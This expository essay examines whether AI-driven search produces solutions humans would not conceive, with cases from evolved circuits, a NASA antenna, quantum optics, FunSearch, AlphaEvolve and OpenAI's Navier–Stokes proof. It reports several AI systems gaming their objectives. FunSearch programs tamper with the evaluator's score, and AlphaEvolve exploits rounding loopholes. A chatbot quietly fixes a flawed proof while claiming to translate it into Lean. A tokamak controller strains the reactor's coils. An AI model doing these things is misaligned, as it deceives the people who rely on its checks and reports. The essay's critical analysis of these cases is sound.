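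In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is in theory a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This gives self-play a fixed target, even if programs fall short of it. That guarantee doesn't hold in Diplomacy, where seven players compete for territory and need allies to succeed. Researchers at Meta trained a Diplomacy program by self-play alone. It did well among copies of itself but badly among players who had learned from people. Similarly, the habits of someone who learned to drive where everyone keeps left work there but cause crashes where everyone keeps right, though neither convention is better.

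Their later program, Diplodocus, learned through self-play with a penalty for straying too far from a model of human play. It competed in Gunboat Diplomacy, a form of the game in which players can't send messages and must infer each other's intentions from their moves. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of the program ranked first and third. Staying close to human play made the program better at its task because it had to play with humans.

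Despite the prior, Diplodocus surprised an expert, Markus Zijlstra, whose account Dharna and colleagues collected. He saw it play Germany, traditionally a land power, with a large navy. This left its western border open to France, but most French players did not attack, because they saw no threat in a German fleet. The strategy depended on that reaction and might stop working if opponents learned to punish it. In another game, Diplodocus played England, abandoned its entire homeland, later retook it, and finished in a very strong position.

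Zijlstra adopted some of these ideas and found that they helped. He still won't play the full German opening, even though he suspects it would improve his average result, because he hates throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in. Experienced players learn to wait and see who is friendly, which gives them steadier results. They may have passed over the opening partly because they wanted consistency, while the program was trained only to raise its average.

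## Physical designs tested in the world

Engineers usually score candidate antennas and circuits in a simulator, a program that calculates how a design would behave. Every simulator simplifies the world, whereas the rules of Go are exact. A search can therefore find solutions that work only in the simulator, such as box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek.

Building and testing a design shows whether it exploits a flaw in the simulator. For example, a circuit that works only because the simulator ignores heat will fail when built. Physical tests therefore provide an independent check, which is important when exploits outnumber discoveries.

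Some researchers measure every candidate on real hardware during the search, so there is no simulator to exploit. But a candidate can still score well by relying on the particular room, instruments or components used in the test. This happened in different ways in two experiments with evolved circuits.

### A tone detector that depended on its chip

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) explains how he evolved one on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by loading new settings into its memory.

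The search used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell computed and which neighbours it exchanged signals with, allowing about 10⁵⁴² settings. Many people thought the task was impossible. An engineer would normally time the incoming wave against a clock, or filter it with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson supplied neither. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the two waves take 0.1 and 1 millisecond to repeat.

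To test a candidate, the computer loaded its settings into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was

fitness = | k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts) | / 10.

A circuit scored higher the more its outputs for the two tones differed, and either tone could produce the high output. The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so when the constants k₁ and k₂ were equal, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned a small score. The search got stuck on such circuits until Thompson adjusted the constants so that these circuits scored zero.

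The best of the first 50 random circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 circuits took about two weeks to test.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. He suspected they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The manufacturer meant the cells to act as logic gates, which are either on or off, but the score didn't require that, so the search could use whatever the transistors did. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the timing relied on a subtle analogue property, possibly stray capacitance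 in the chip.

Thompson gives a good reason to think engineers would not have designed this circuit. To design it on paper, they would have to account for every electrical interaction on the chip at once. That isn't practical, so they divide circuits into modules and restrict how the modules affect each other. Those restrictions exclude circuits like Thompson's. He thinks his circuit used much less silicon than a human design would have, though he admits that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

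The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady outside that range. Thompson tested this by heating the chip to 43 °C and cooling it to 23.5 °C. When he loaded the circuit's settings into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. A different circuit from the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new position, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there. The original circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same type.

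The circuit is valid if the goal was to separate two tones on that chip in that laboratory. But a manufacturer would want it to work on every chip of that type, and by that standard it fails. To find circuits that meet this standard, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

### An oscillator that was a radio

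The second experiment, which Bird and Layzell described in 2002, produced a fragile result and also used a faulty score. Layzell wanted a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steadily repeating signal. Oscillators normally get their timing from a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he tried to evolve an oscillator from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches.

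For any output above 60 hertz, the score was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the size of the output signal, k is a constant, and f is the average frequency over 20 samples taken within 2 milliseconds. The second term includes the ratio of the lowest frequency to the highest, f_min / f_max, so a steadier signal scores higher. A constant 25,000 hertz makes this term 25,000k. If the signal varies between 20,000 and 25,000 hertz and averages 22,500, the term is 0.8 × 22,500k, or 18,000k.

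Layzell added the first term, a, to reward any strong output, even noise, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and earlier searches that rewarded only oscillation had failed. Like the extra rewards for grasping a brick in the stacking experiment, the term gave the search somewhere to start but also made it possible to score without completing the task.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays electrical signals, showed only weak signals whose frequency changed rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that some of these circuits were apparently amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The circuit board's tracks served as an aerial, and the signals stayed stable long enough to pass a 2-millisecond test.

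Both experiments produced circuits that relied on physical effects nobody had specified. Thompson's circuit did what he wanted as long as conditions stayed close to those in which it evolved. Layzell's radio never generated an oscillation of its own, even under ideal conditions, so it was an exploit. A physical evaluator didn't prevent this, because the formula measured the output signal regardless of its source.

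Other circuits in Layzell's work are harder to classify. Some oscillated properly until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits used the oscilloscope as a path to 0 volts and stopped working without it. Even in the successful oscillators, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. A designer who needed a dependable component would reject all of these circuits.

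Bird and Layzell see the radio as a different kind of achievement because the search had in effect built a sensor that nobody had asked for. They argue that a simulation could not have done this, since a programmer must decide in advance which features of the surroundings can affect the circuit. The programmer would not have included radio waves from a nearby computer. This is a strong argument for testing on real hardware, and it also explains why such tests are hard to protect from exploits. The radio is weak evidence that search can find what humans would never conceive, since people had been building radio receivers for about a century.

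### An evolved antenna in orbit

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) needed antennas for three satellites weighing about 25 kilograms each. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved the design in a simulator and then tested it physically, so the search could not adapt to the quirks of a test room.

The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 centimetres high and wide. In every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical, it had to radiate at least as strongly as an ideal antenna that spreads its power equally in all directions. The requirements also limited how much power could bounce back at the antenna's connection instead of leaving as radio waves, in effect to less than 1 percent at the transmitting frequency and 4 percent at the receiving frequency.

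The encoding described antennas as sequences of instructions drawn from a small set. One instruction added a length of wire at the current position, and three others rotated the building direction, each about a different axis. The search altered these sequences, and the simulator calculated how each resulting antenna would perform. In the first version, people required four identical arms, so the search evolved one arm and the program added three rotated copies. The score, where lower was better, multiplied penalties for reflected power, for falling short of the desired signal strength, and for the number of directions in which the signal was too weak.

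During the first antenna's flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit. The antenna now also had to work in directions close to the vertical, where a symmetrical four-armed design has a blind spot. Linden and colleagues switched to a single unbranched arm, partly because branching wires had proved hard to make accurately. They also replaced one of the penalties to favour even coverage as the satellite spun. They had a new prototype within a month, which met the requirements in a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006 with the evolved antenna on board. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary of the work, describes the antennas as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

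A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission, built from four wires wound in a helix. Each satellite carries two antennas, so Linden and colleagues compared pairs on a model of the spacecraft:

| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional | 38% |
| One conventional, one evolved | 80% |
| Two evolved | 93% |

The evolved antenna also took about three person-months to design and make, compared with five for the conventional one. The figures come from the team that evolved the antenna, and they compare it with one contractor's work, not with the best that antenna designers could do.

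Linden and colleagues think expert designers would probably not have produced the antenna's odd, organic-looking shape. That seems likely, since there is no obvious reason to bend a wire that way. But people chose the type of antenna from past experience, and the search then tried far more variations than an engineer could. It found an unfamiliar shape but no new principle for how antennas work. The same group also evolved a component for a later communications satellite, using a single design to meet two specifications that were originally meant to have separate designs. Laboratory measurements agreed well with the simulation, but the component had not flown when they described it.

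### Krenn's tenth dimension

A new principle would be better evidence than a new shape that AI search can go beyond human ideas. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked even when they are apart. In an account that Dharna and colleagues collected, he says he thought for a few days that the program had found a new principle.

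The program's toolbox contained virtual versions of the equipment in his laboratory, including lasers, beam splitters and holographic plates. The program assembled items at random, calculated the resulting quantum state by simulating how each item transforms light, and reported any state with the kind of entanglement Krenn wanted. It also added successful arrangements to the toolbox so that later attempts could use them as single parts.

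Colours can illustrate the dimension of entanglement. If both photons in a pair can be red or both can be green, the entanglement has two dimensions. Adding blue makes three. Krenn allowed two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three-dimensional entanglement. Combining the three possibilities for one pair with the three for the other gives 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, which he assumed was the limit.

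When Krenn returned a week later, the program had found a state with ten dimensions. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's arrangement, the photons were in a quantum superposition of all coming from the first crystal and all coming from the second. Their paths overlapped so that they appeared to have passed through both crystals. The photons' source was now another property that could contribute to the entanglement, and Krenn's calculation had left it out.

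After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from a 1991 experiment by Leonard Mandel's group. Krenn hadn't known about the experiment, but he says nobody had connected its technique with this sort of complex entanglement before. Once his group understood the arrangement, they extended the idea to many other cases by hand, and in 2017 they published it as "entanglement by path identity". Krenn remarks that nobody who wrote the paper invented its central theoretical idea.

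The group then counted the ways to combine more photon sources. For one, two, three and four sources, the numbers were 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences gave the same numbers for a problem in graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Take an even number of points, join every point to every other, and divide the lines into groups so that each group pairs off all the points. With four points, A, B, C and D, there is only one way to do this:

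- AB with CD
- AC with BD
- AD with BC

With six points there are 6 ways, and with eight there are 6,240. Krenn and his colleagues followed up the match and found they could describe quantum experiments as graphs with coloured and weighted lines. They can now translate a question about photons into graph theory, answer it there, and translate the answer back. People have used this method to predict new kinds of interference, and several groups have observed some of the predicted effects in the laboratory.

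Whether Krenn's case counts as a solution humans would never conceive depends on what "never conceive" means. People had conceived the basic technique 23 years before the program found it. Physicists had apparently missed its use for complex entanglement in all that time, although it is unclear from the account how many were looking. Krenn's group understood the idea within days and then took it much further than the program had. The limit of nine was one researcher's assumption rather than a tested law of physics.

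The link to graph theory may be the most original result, but the program was not searching for it. People found it by taking an unexpected answer seriously and noticing a pattern in some numbers. A search can therefore contribute to an idea that neither the program nor its users would have produced alone, which makes it hard to divide the credit.

### Newer designs, built and unbuilt

Krenn has since applied automated design to gravitational-wave detectors, which use laser light to measure tiny distortions of space. *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2025) reports layouts that outperform the best known human designs in simulation and could increase the volume of the universe that a detector can observe by up to 50 times. No observatory has built one of these layouts, so this figure depends on how well the simulator represents the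 noise and imperfections of a real instrument.

Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University reported in 2024 that their method could design irregular metal structures for high-frequency wireless chips within minutes. Engineers usually start from a small set of regular templates. The researchers had amplifiers with such structures manufactured, then measured how they performed, which is good evidence that the designs work. It is harder to tell whether engineers would have found them, because most had little reason to try shapes they couldn't easily analyse.

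### Coils that were not meant for the job

A design can also work on real equipment and still be a bad solution. Researchers trained a neural network to control the plasma in a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds extremely hot gas in place with magnetic coils. They worked with physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center, who had spent years refining their own controllers and doubted that a neural network could match them. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, recalls that the first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed the physicists.

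The controller did so partly with coils that engineers had installed for a different purpose, and using them this way put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again, because they feared it would eventually break the reactor. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it, and the new version also kept the plasma stable.

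The original controller had met its objective on a real reactor, without exploiting a simulator fault or fooling an instrument. The intended goal also included keeping the machine intact, but nobody had added that to the score. The physicists recognised the problem because they understood the machine. A two-second test would probably not have revealed it, since the damage might have appeared only after repeated use.

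Riedmiller says that a human would never have used those coils for this task. Human engineers had a good reason to avoid the strategy, so "never" is not evidence of a blind spot here. The controller found the strategy because it lacked their knowledge. Before crediting a search with a solution that experts would not have tried, it is worth asking them why.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

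In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced the discovery of a new enzyme system. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the work began with about 950 software agents, all running the company's Claude model, searching an existing database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and selected 20 for closer study.

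In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a series of short, repeating pieces of DNA beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and the other for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic called the new system ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases". According to the company, its scientists gave the initial instructions and carried out the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to pursue. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the instructions were to look for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases.

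Nobody yet knows what ART does. Anthropic released its results in a preprint, before peer review, and wrote that early experiments suggested ART might be programmable, as CRISPR is. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeated DNA "genuinely intriguing" in remarks Anthropic released. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved in the work, told reporters that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Confirming an unusual pattern in DNA is fairly easy, but showing that ART is a useful gene-editing tool would require much more evidence.

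A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had used Claude regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, sharing key findings with it in the process. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later versions of the model.

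Anthropic denies this. It said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work. It also says Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the reverse transcriptase. The company's claim is about the repeating pattern and the associated protein, which Mestre says his group had found more than a year earlier.

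If Mestre is right about what his group found, the case can't show that humans would never have conceived the discovery, because his group had already made it. That would be true whether the model got the central idea from his findings in its training data, which is disputed, or reached it independently. Outsiders can't yet check his account against a published paper, but dated drafts and laboratory records could help establish who made the discovery first.

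The search may still have been much faster. Scripps News cites Anthropic's estimate that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this type of analysis, which the agents completed in 21 hours. That comparison covers sifting the data and choosing candidates, so the 21 hours isn't comparable to the Copenhagen group's four years, which presumably included much more than first spotting the pattern.

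The dispute also shows a weakness in judging novelty by published work. Anthropic could truthfully say it knew of no earlier paper, even if another laboratory had already made the discovery. When researchers routinely discuss unpublished results with the same models that companies use for discovery, a literature search can't establish that an idea was new to everyone, or that the model reached it unaided. To check whether the model had help, independent investigators would need to know what information it had been given, including any private material in its training data.

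## Mathematics: results that can be checked

Biologists may need years to find out what an enzyme does, but anyone with a calculator can check some mathematical discoveries in minutes. Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. In the 1960s, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin ran a direct computer search and found

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

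Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, so the conjecture is false. The disproof doesn't depend on how the computer chose the numbers or whether anyone trusts the computer. A search can't exploit simulator bugs or camera angles here, because the check is an exact calculation.

### What a check settles

A list of examples cannot prove a claim about infinitely many cases, so mathematicians need a proof. They can write one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A language model may propose thousands of bad arguments, but the computer rejects any that contain an invalid step.

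The check covers only the statement that someone typed in, which may not be the one they meant. Odrzywołek gives an example from Lean, which requires the logarithm to have a value at zero and sets it to 0, where textbooks leave it undefined. So the rule exp(ln x) = x fails in Lean at x = 0, because exp(0) is 1. A careless formal statement can therefore be false when the intended one is true, or easy to prove when the intended one is hard. It is then a faulty objective, like the timetable score that ignored clashes. Experts can usually guard against this by reading the statement, which tends to be far shorter than the proof.

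Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is new or valuable. It accepts any valid proof, whether it shows that 2 + 2 = 4 or solves a famous problem.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch and tried it on the cap set problem. Each point is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest possible one.

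With eight digits there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points. People wrote a program that gives every point a priority, considers the points from highest priority to lowest, and adds each one unless it would complete a line. FunSearch changes only the priority function:

1. It picks two good priority functions from its store and shows them to a language model, in order of score.
2. The model writes a new version.
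3. The evaluator runs the new version, discards it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise counts the points in the resulting cap set.
4. FunSearch stores the new function with its score and starts again. It keeps several separate populations and periodically replaces the weakest ones.

One simple priority function ranks points that contain no 2 first. Three different points made only of 0s and 1s can't form a line, because a line needs all three digits in any position where its points differ. This gives a cap set of 2⁸ = 256 points, to which no other point can be added. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

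FunSearch also helped to improve a result about cap sets made from very long lists of digits. Mathematicians had shown that the largest cap sets grow at least as fast as about 2.2180ⁿ, where n is the length of each list, and FunSearch helped to raise this to 2.2202ⁿ. This is a small step, since the best upper limit is about 2.756ⁿ.

Because FunSearch produces short programs, people could read them and see how the sets were built. In the work on long lists, the researchers noticed that one program's set had a symmetry they had not asked for. The positions fell into four groups of three, and rotating the digits within a group left the set unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with symmetries of this kind, which made the search space much smaller, and it found the better growth rate there. As in Krenn's work with photons, people developed a method from an odd example that the machine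 had produced.

Exact mathematics did not prevent the tampering that Dharna and colleagues report, because FunSearch's candidates are programs. A program that can reach the evaluator's data can change its score without building a larger set. But the result can be checked without relying on the score, because it is a list of 512 points. These points form 130,816 pairs. For each pair, only one other point would complete a line, and a short separate program can confirm that this point isn't on the list.

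### AlphaEvolve's trial on many problems

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) gives a better idea of how often such searches succeed than a single success can. The system works much like FunSearch but can rewrite whole programs instead of one short function. Its developers tried it on more than 50 open problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and improved on it on about 20 percent.

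The large share of matches suggests that people had already done well on most of these problems, although the language models' training data probably included many of the known constructions. The improvements also vary in importance. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians knew how to arrange 592 equal spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593.

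AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Applying a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Anyone can verify the new method by expanding its formulas. Used repeatedly on larger n × n grids, it reduces the number of steps from about n^2.807 to n^2.792. But mathematicians already had other methods with much lower exponents, so the result matters less in theory than the 56 years since Strassen's method might suggest.

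Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner later ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They found that AlphaEvolve was good at exploiting loopholes in their evaluators, including rounding errors. For example, if a program tests whether two spheres overlap with rounded distances, a search can fit in an extra sphere by letting many spheres overlap very slightly. Checking with exact whole numbers removes that loophole.

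All these problems have a numerical score that improves gradually, which this kind of search needs. The trials therefore don't show how well it would do on problems where a partial answer scores zero.

### Ten solutions that already existed

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, objected. He explained that his site lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

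Finding those papers was useful, since the relevant result may be in an old journal under an unfamiliar title. But people had already conceived every one of the solutions. The mistake came from treating one man's list as a complete record of what mathematicians had published. A proof checker would not have caught it, because the proofs could all be correct.

### Points at distance one

Seven months later, an OpenAI model produced a result about an Erdős problem that really was open. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if n points are placed on a flat surface.

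A square grid with 100 points on each side has 10,000 points. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, there are 19,800 such pairs. Shrinking the grid so that five steps make one unit gives many more, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point can then have partners three steps across and four up, as well as five steps straight along. Other distances do better still:

| Grid steps in one unit | Possible partners of a point far from the edge | Pairs one unit apart |
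|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 19,800 |
| 5 | 12 | 56,248 |
| √65 | 16 | 72,144 |
| √325 | 24 | 94,280 |

The best distances are square roots of numbers that are sums of two squares in many ways, such as 325 = 1² + 18² = 6² + 17² = 10² + 15². Erdős used larger grids and well-chosen distances to make the count grow slightly faster than n, as n to the power of 1 plus an amount that shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In 1984, Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the count can't grow faster than n^(4/3), which left a wide gap between Erdős's construction and the proven limit.

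On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for arbitrarily large n. Because Erdős's conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit, no finite list of examples could contradict it, and disproving it required a general construction and a proof.

The proof uses algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. The grid corresponds to one such system, in which the point a steps across and b steps up stands for the complex number a + bi. The ways of writing 325 as a sum of two squares correspond to ways of factorising it in this system. Richer systems have more complicated factorisations, which is a reason to look there for arrangements that beat the grid. Mathematicians checked the argument, and one of them,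 Will Sawin, then did further work on the problem.

According to Bloom, people had missed it because specialists in one field overlook tools from another. Someone who studies arrangements of points may never have needed the relevant number theory, and a number theorist may never have thought about the problem. If Bloom is right, the model's creativity was the kind Boden calls combinational.

This is good evidence that people would not have found the solution within a realistic time. The problem was famous, its answer mattered to specialists, and it stayed open for 80 years. The evidence is weaker because we don't know how many people tried to disprove the conjecture. Those who believed Erdős had little reason to look for a better arrangement, so some of the 80 years may have gone into trying to prove something false. There is also no sign that the idea is beyond people, since they could follow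 it and build on it once they saw it.

### The Jacobian conjecture and brute force

Some mathematicians are less impressed by a counterexample announced in July 2026, though it looks like a similar achievement. It concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and use polynomials to produce another list of the same length. For example, one map takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and the map from (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it. The first map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point, equals 1 everywhere.

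Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on 19 July. According to Odrzywołek, it shows that the conjecture is false for three or more variables. Such a counterexample is easy to verify. One confirms that the determinant is a non-zero constant, then finds two different points that the map sends to the same place, which means that no map can undo it.

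The mathematician Blumberg thinks this result shows little beyond a machine's ability to check many cases. Odrzywołek lists other conjectures resolved that summer, including one about routing traffic through networks and one from 1873 about the points where the forces from several electric charges cancel. He argues that brute-force search could have resolved some of them many years ago, but "no one tried hard enough". He therefore sees the results as evidence that scientists neglected brute force, rather than as a sign of general intelligence in machines.

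If he is right, the counterexample is weaker evidence that the search was clever, but it still supports the claim that people would not have found the answer, since they hadn't found it in 87 years.

Calling the search "brute force" may also make it sound easier than it was. A map in three variables consists of three polynomials, each with 20 coefficients if its degree is three or less. Even if every coefficient must be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁶⁰ such maps, or about 4 × 10²⁸. Testing a billion a second would take more than a trillion years. A successful search must therefore start with some idea of which maps are worth trying, and finding that idea may take most of the ingenuity.

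### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth under these equations, or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each.

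*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 8 September 2026) announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents produced the proof, running on a model that the public can't use. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, they reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

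The fluid in this proof starts at rest, so an outside force has to set it moving. The official problem explicitly allows such a force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company's claim to have established statements C and D, two of the four that the institute would accept as a solution. The proof therefore meets the objective as the institute wrote it. Many mathematicians also want to know whether a fluid that is already moving can blow up with no outside force, which this proof doesn't settle.

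#### Two proofs where there should be one

OpenAI released a written paper and a Lean version, but checking one does not necessarily check the other. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. They asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean. It used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

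The chatbot met its objective of producing code that Lean accepts, but it did not complete the task of translating the argument. Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's release. At one step, the paper controls the size of a function by using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the Lean code uses five. The code therefore proves a weaker result there, by a slightly different method. At another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

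They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. They also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate all mathematical writing, but people can still compare a single paper with its code, as they themselves did. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

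#### Where the claim stands

Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the institute's review process as "deliberately unhurried". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that a solution must have been in print for at least two years and won general acceptance before the institute will consider it. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

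On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper that claims a blowup with no outside force. They had used AI heavily. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release with the paper, so outsiders could not yet check it fully. At the end of November, the version without a force was therefore still a claim, while Lean had verified the version with one.

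### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. If each group solved one problem, the model would have solved about 9 percent of them. But this isn't a reliable success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some may be wrong.

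OpenAI had checked some proofs in Lean and acknowledged that others might contain errors. It withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 percent of the release, but that figure counts only errors found so far, and reading hundreds of long papers takes a long time.

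A sign error in a written proof is different from an exploit of a proof checker. When a reader or another model judges whether an argument looks convincing, a flawed proof can be accepted because its errors are hard to find. The advantages of exact checking apply only to results that have been checked that way.

On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another Millennium Prize Problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until outsiders can examine it, the announcement is much weaker evidence than the Navier–Stokes code, which anyone can download and run.

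### How much human mathematics went in

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, these mathematical systems all learned from human mathematics. Language models train on textbooks, papers and code, and their results use terms that mathematicians invented. People also chose the problems, many of them famous because others had already found them hard and interesting.

The Navier–Stokes proof had more specific human help. Scientific American traces the approach to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who saw that an often-overlooked part of the equations might be enough to make them break down. About a year before the announcement, Buckmaster began working on their idea with Alpöge and Anthropic's language models. In August 2026 they used it to prove a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI's proof follows a similar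 method, according to Howlett in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on his and Alpöge's work, some of which they had stored in the company's coding tool. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen any of the work before its public release, and that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence through training. But the company says it began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Even a rumour can help a search by suggesting which problems are worth a lot of computing.

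This makes it hard to argue that people would never have found a proof. Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, told NPR that everyone expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. The agents found a proof first, but specialists, who were also using AI, were close behind or working on a related approach.

The agents' clearest advantage was persistence. While working on Navier–Stokes, they sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. If a token is about three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to finish. Results like this one are therefore good tests of whether a machine can recombine human ideas and keep going for longer than people would, but they can't show what a search would find if it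 started without those ideas.

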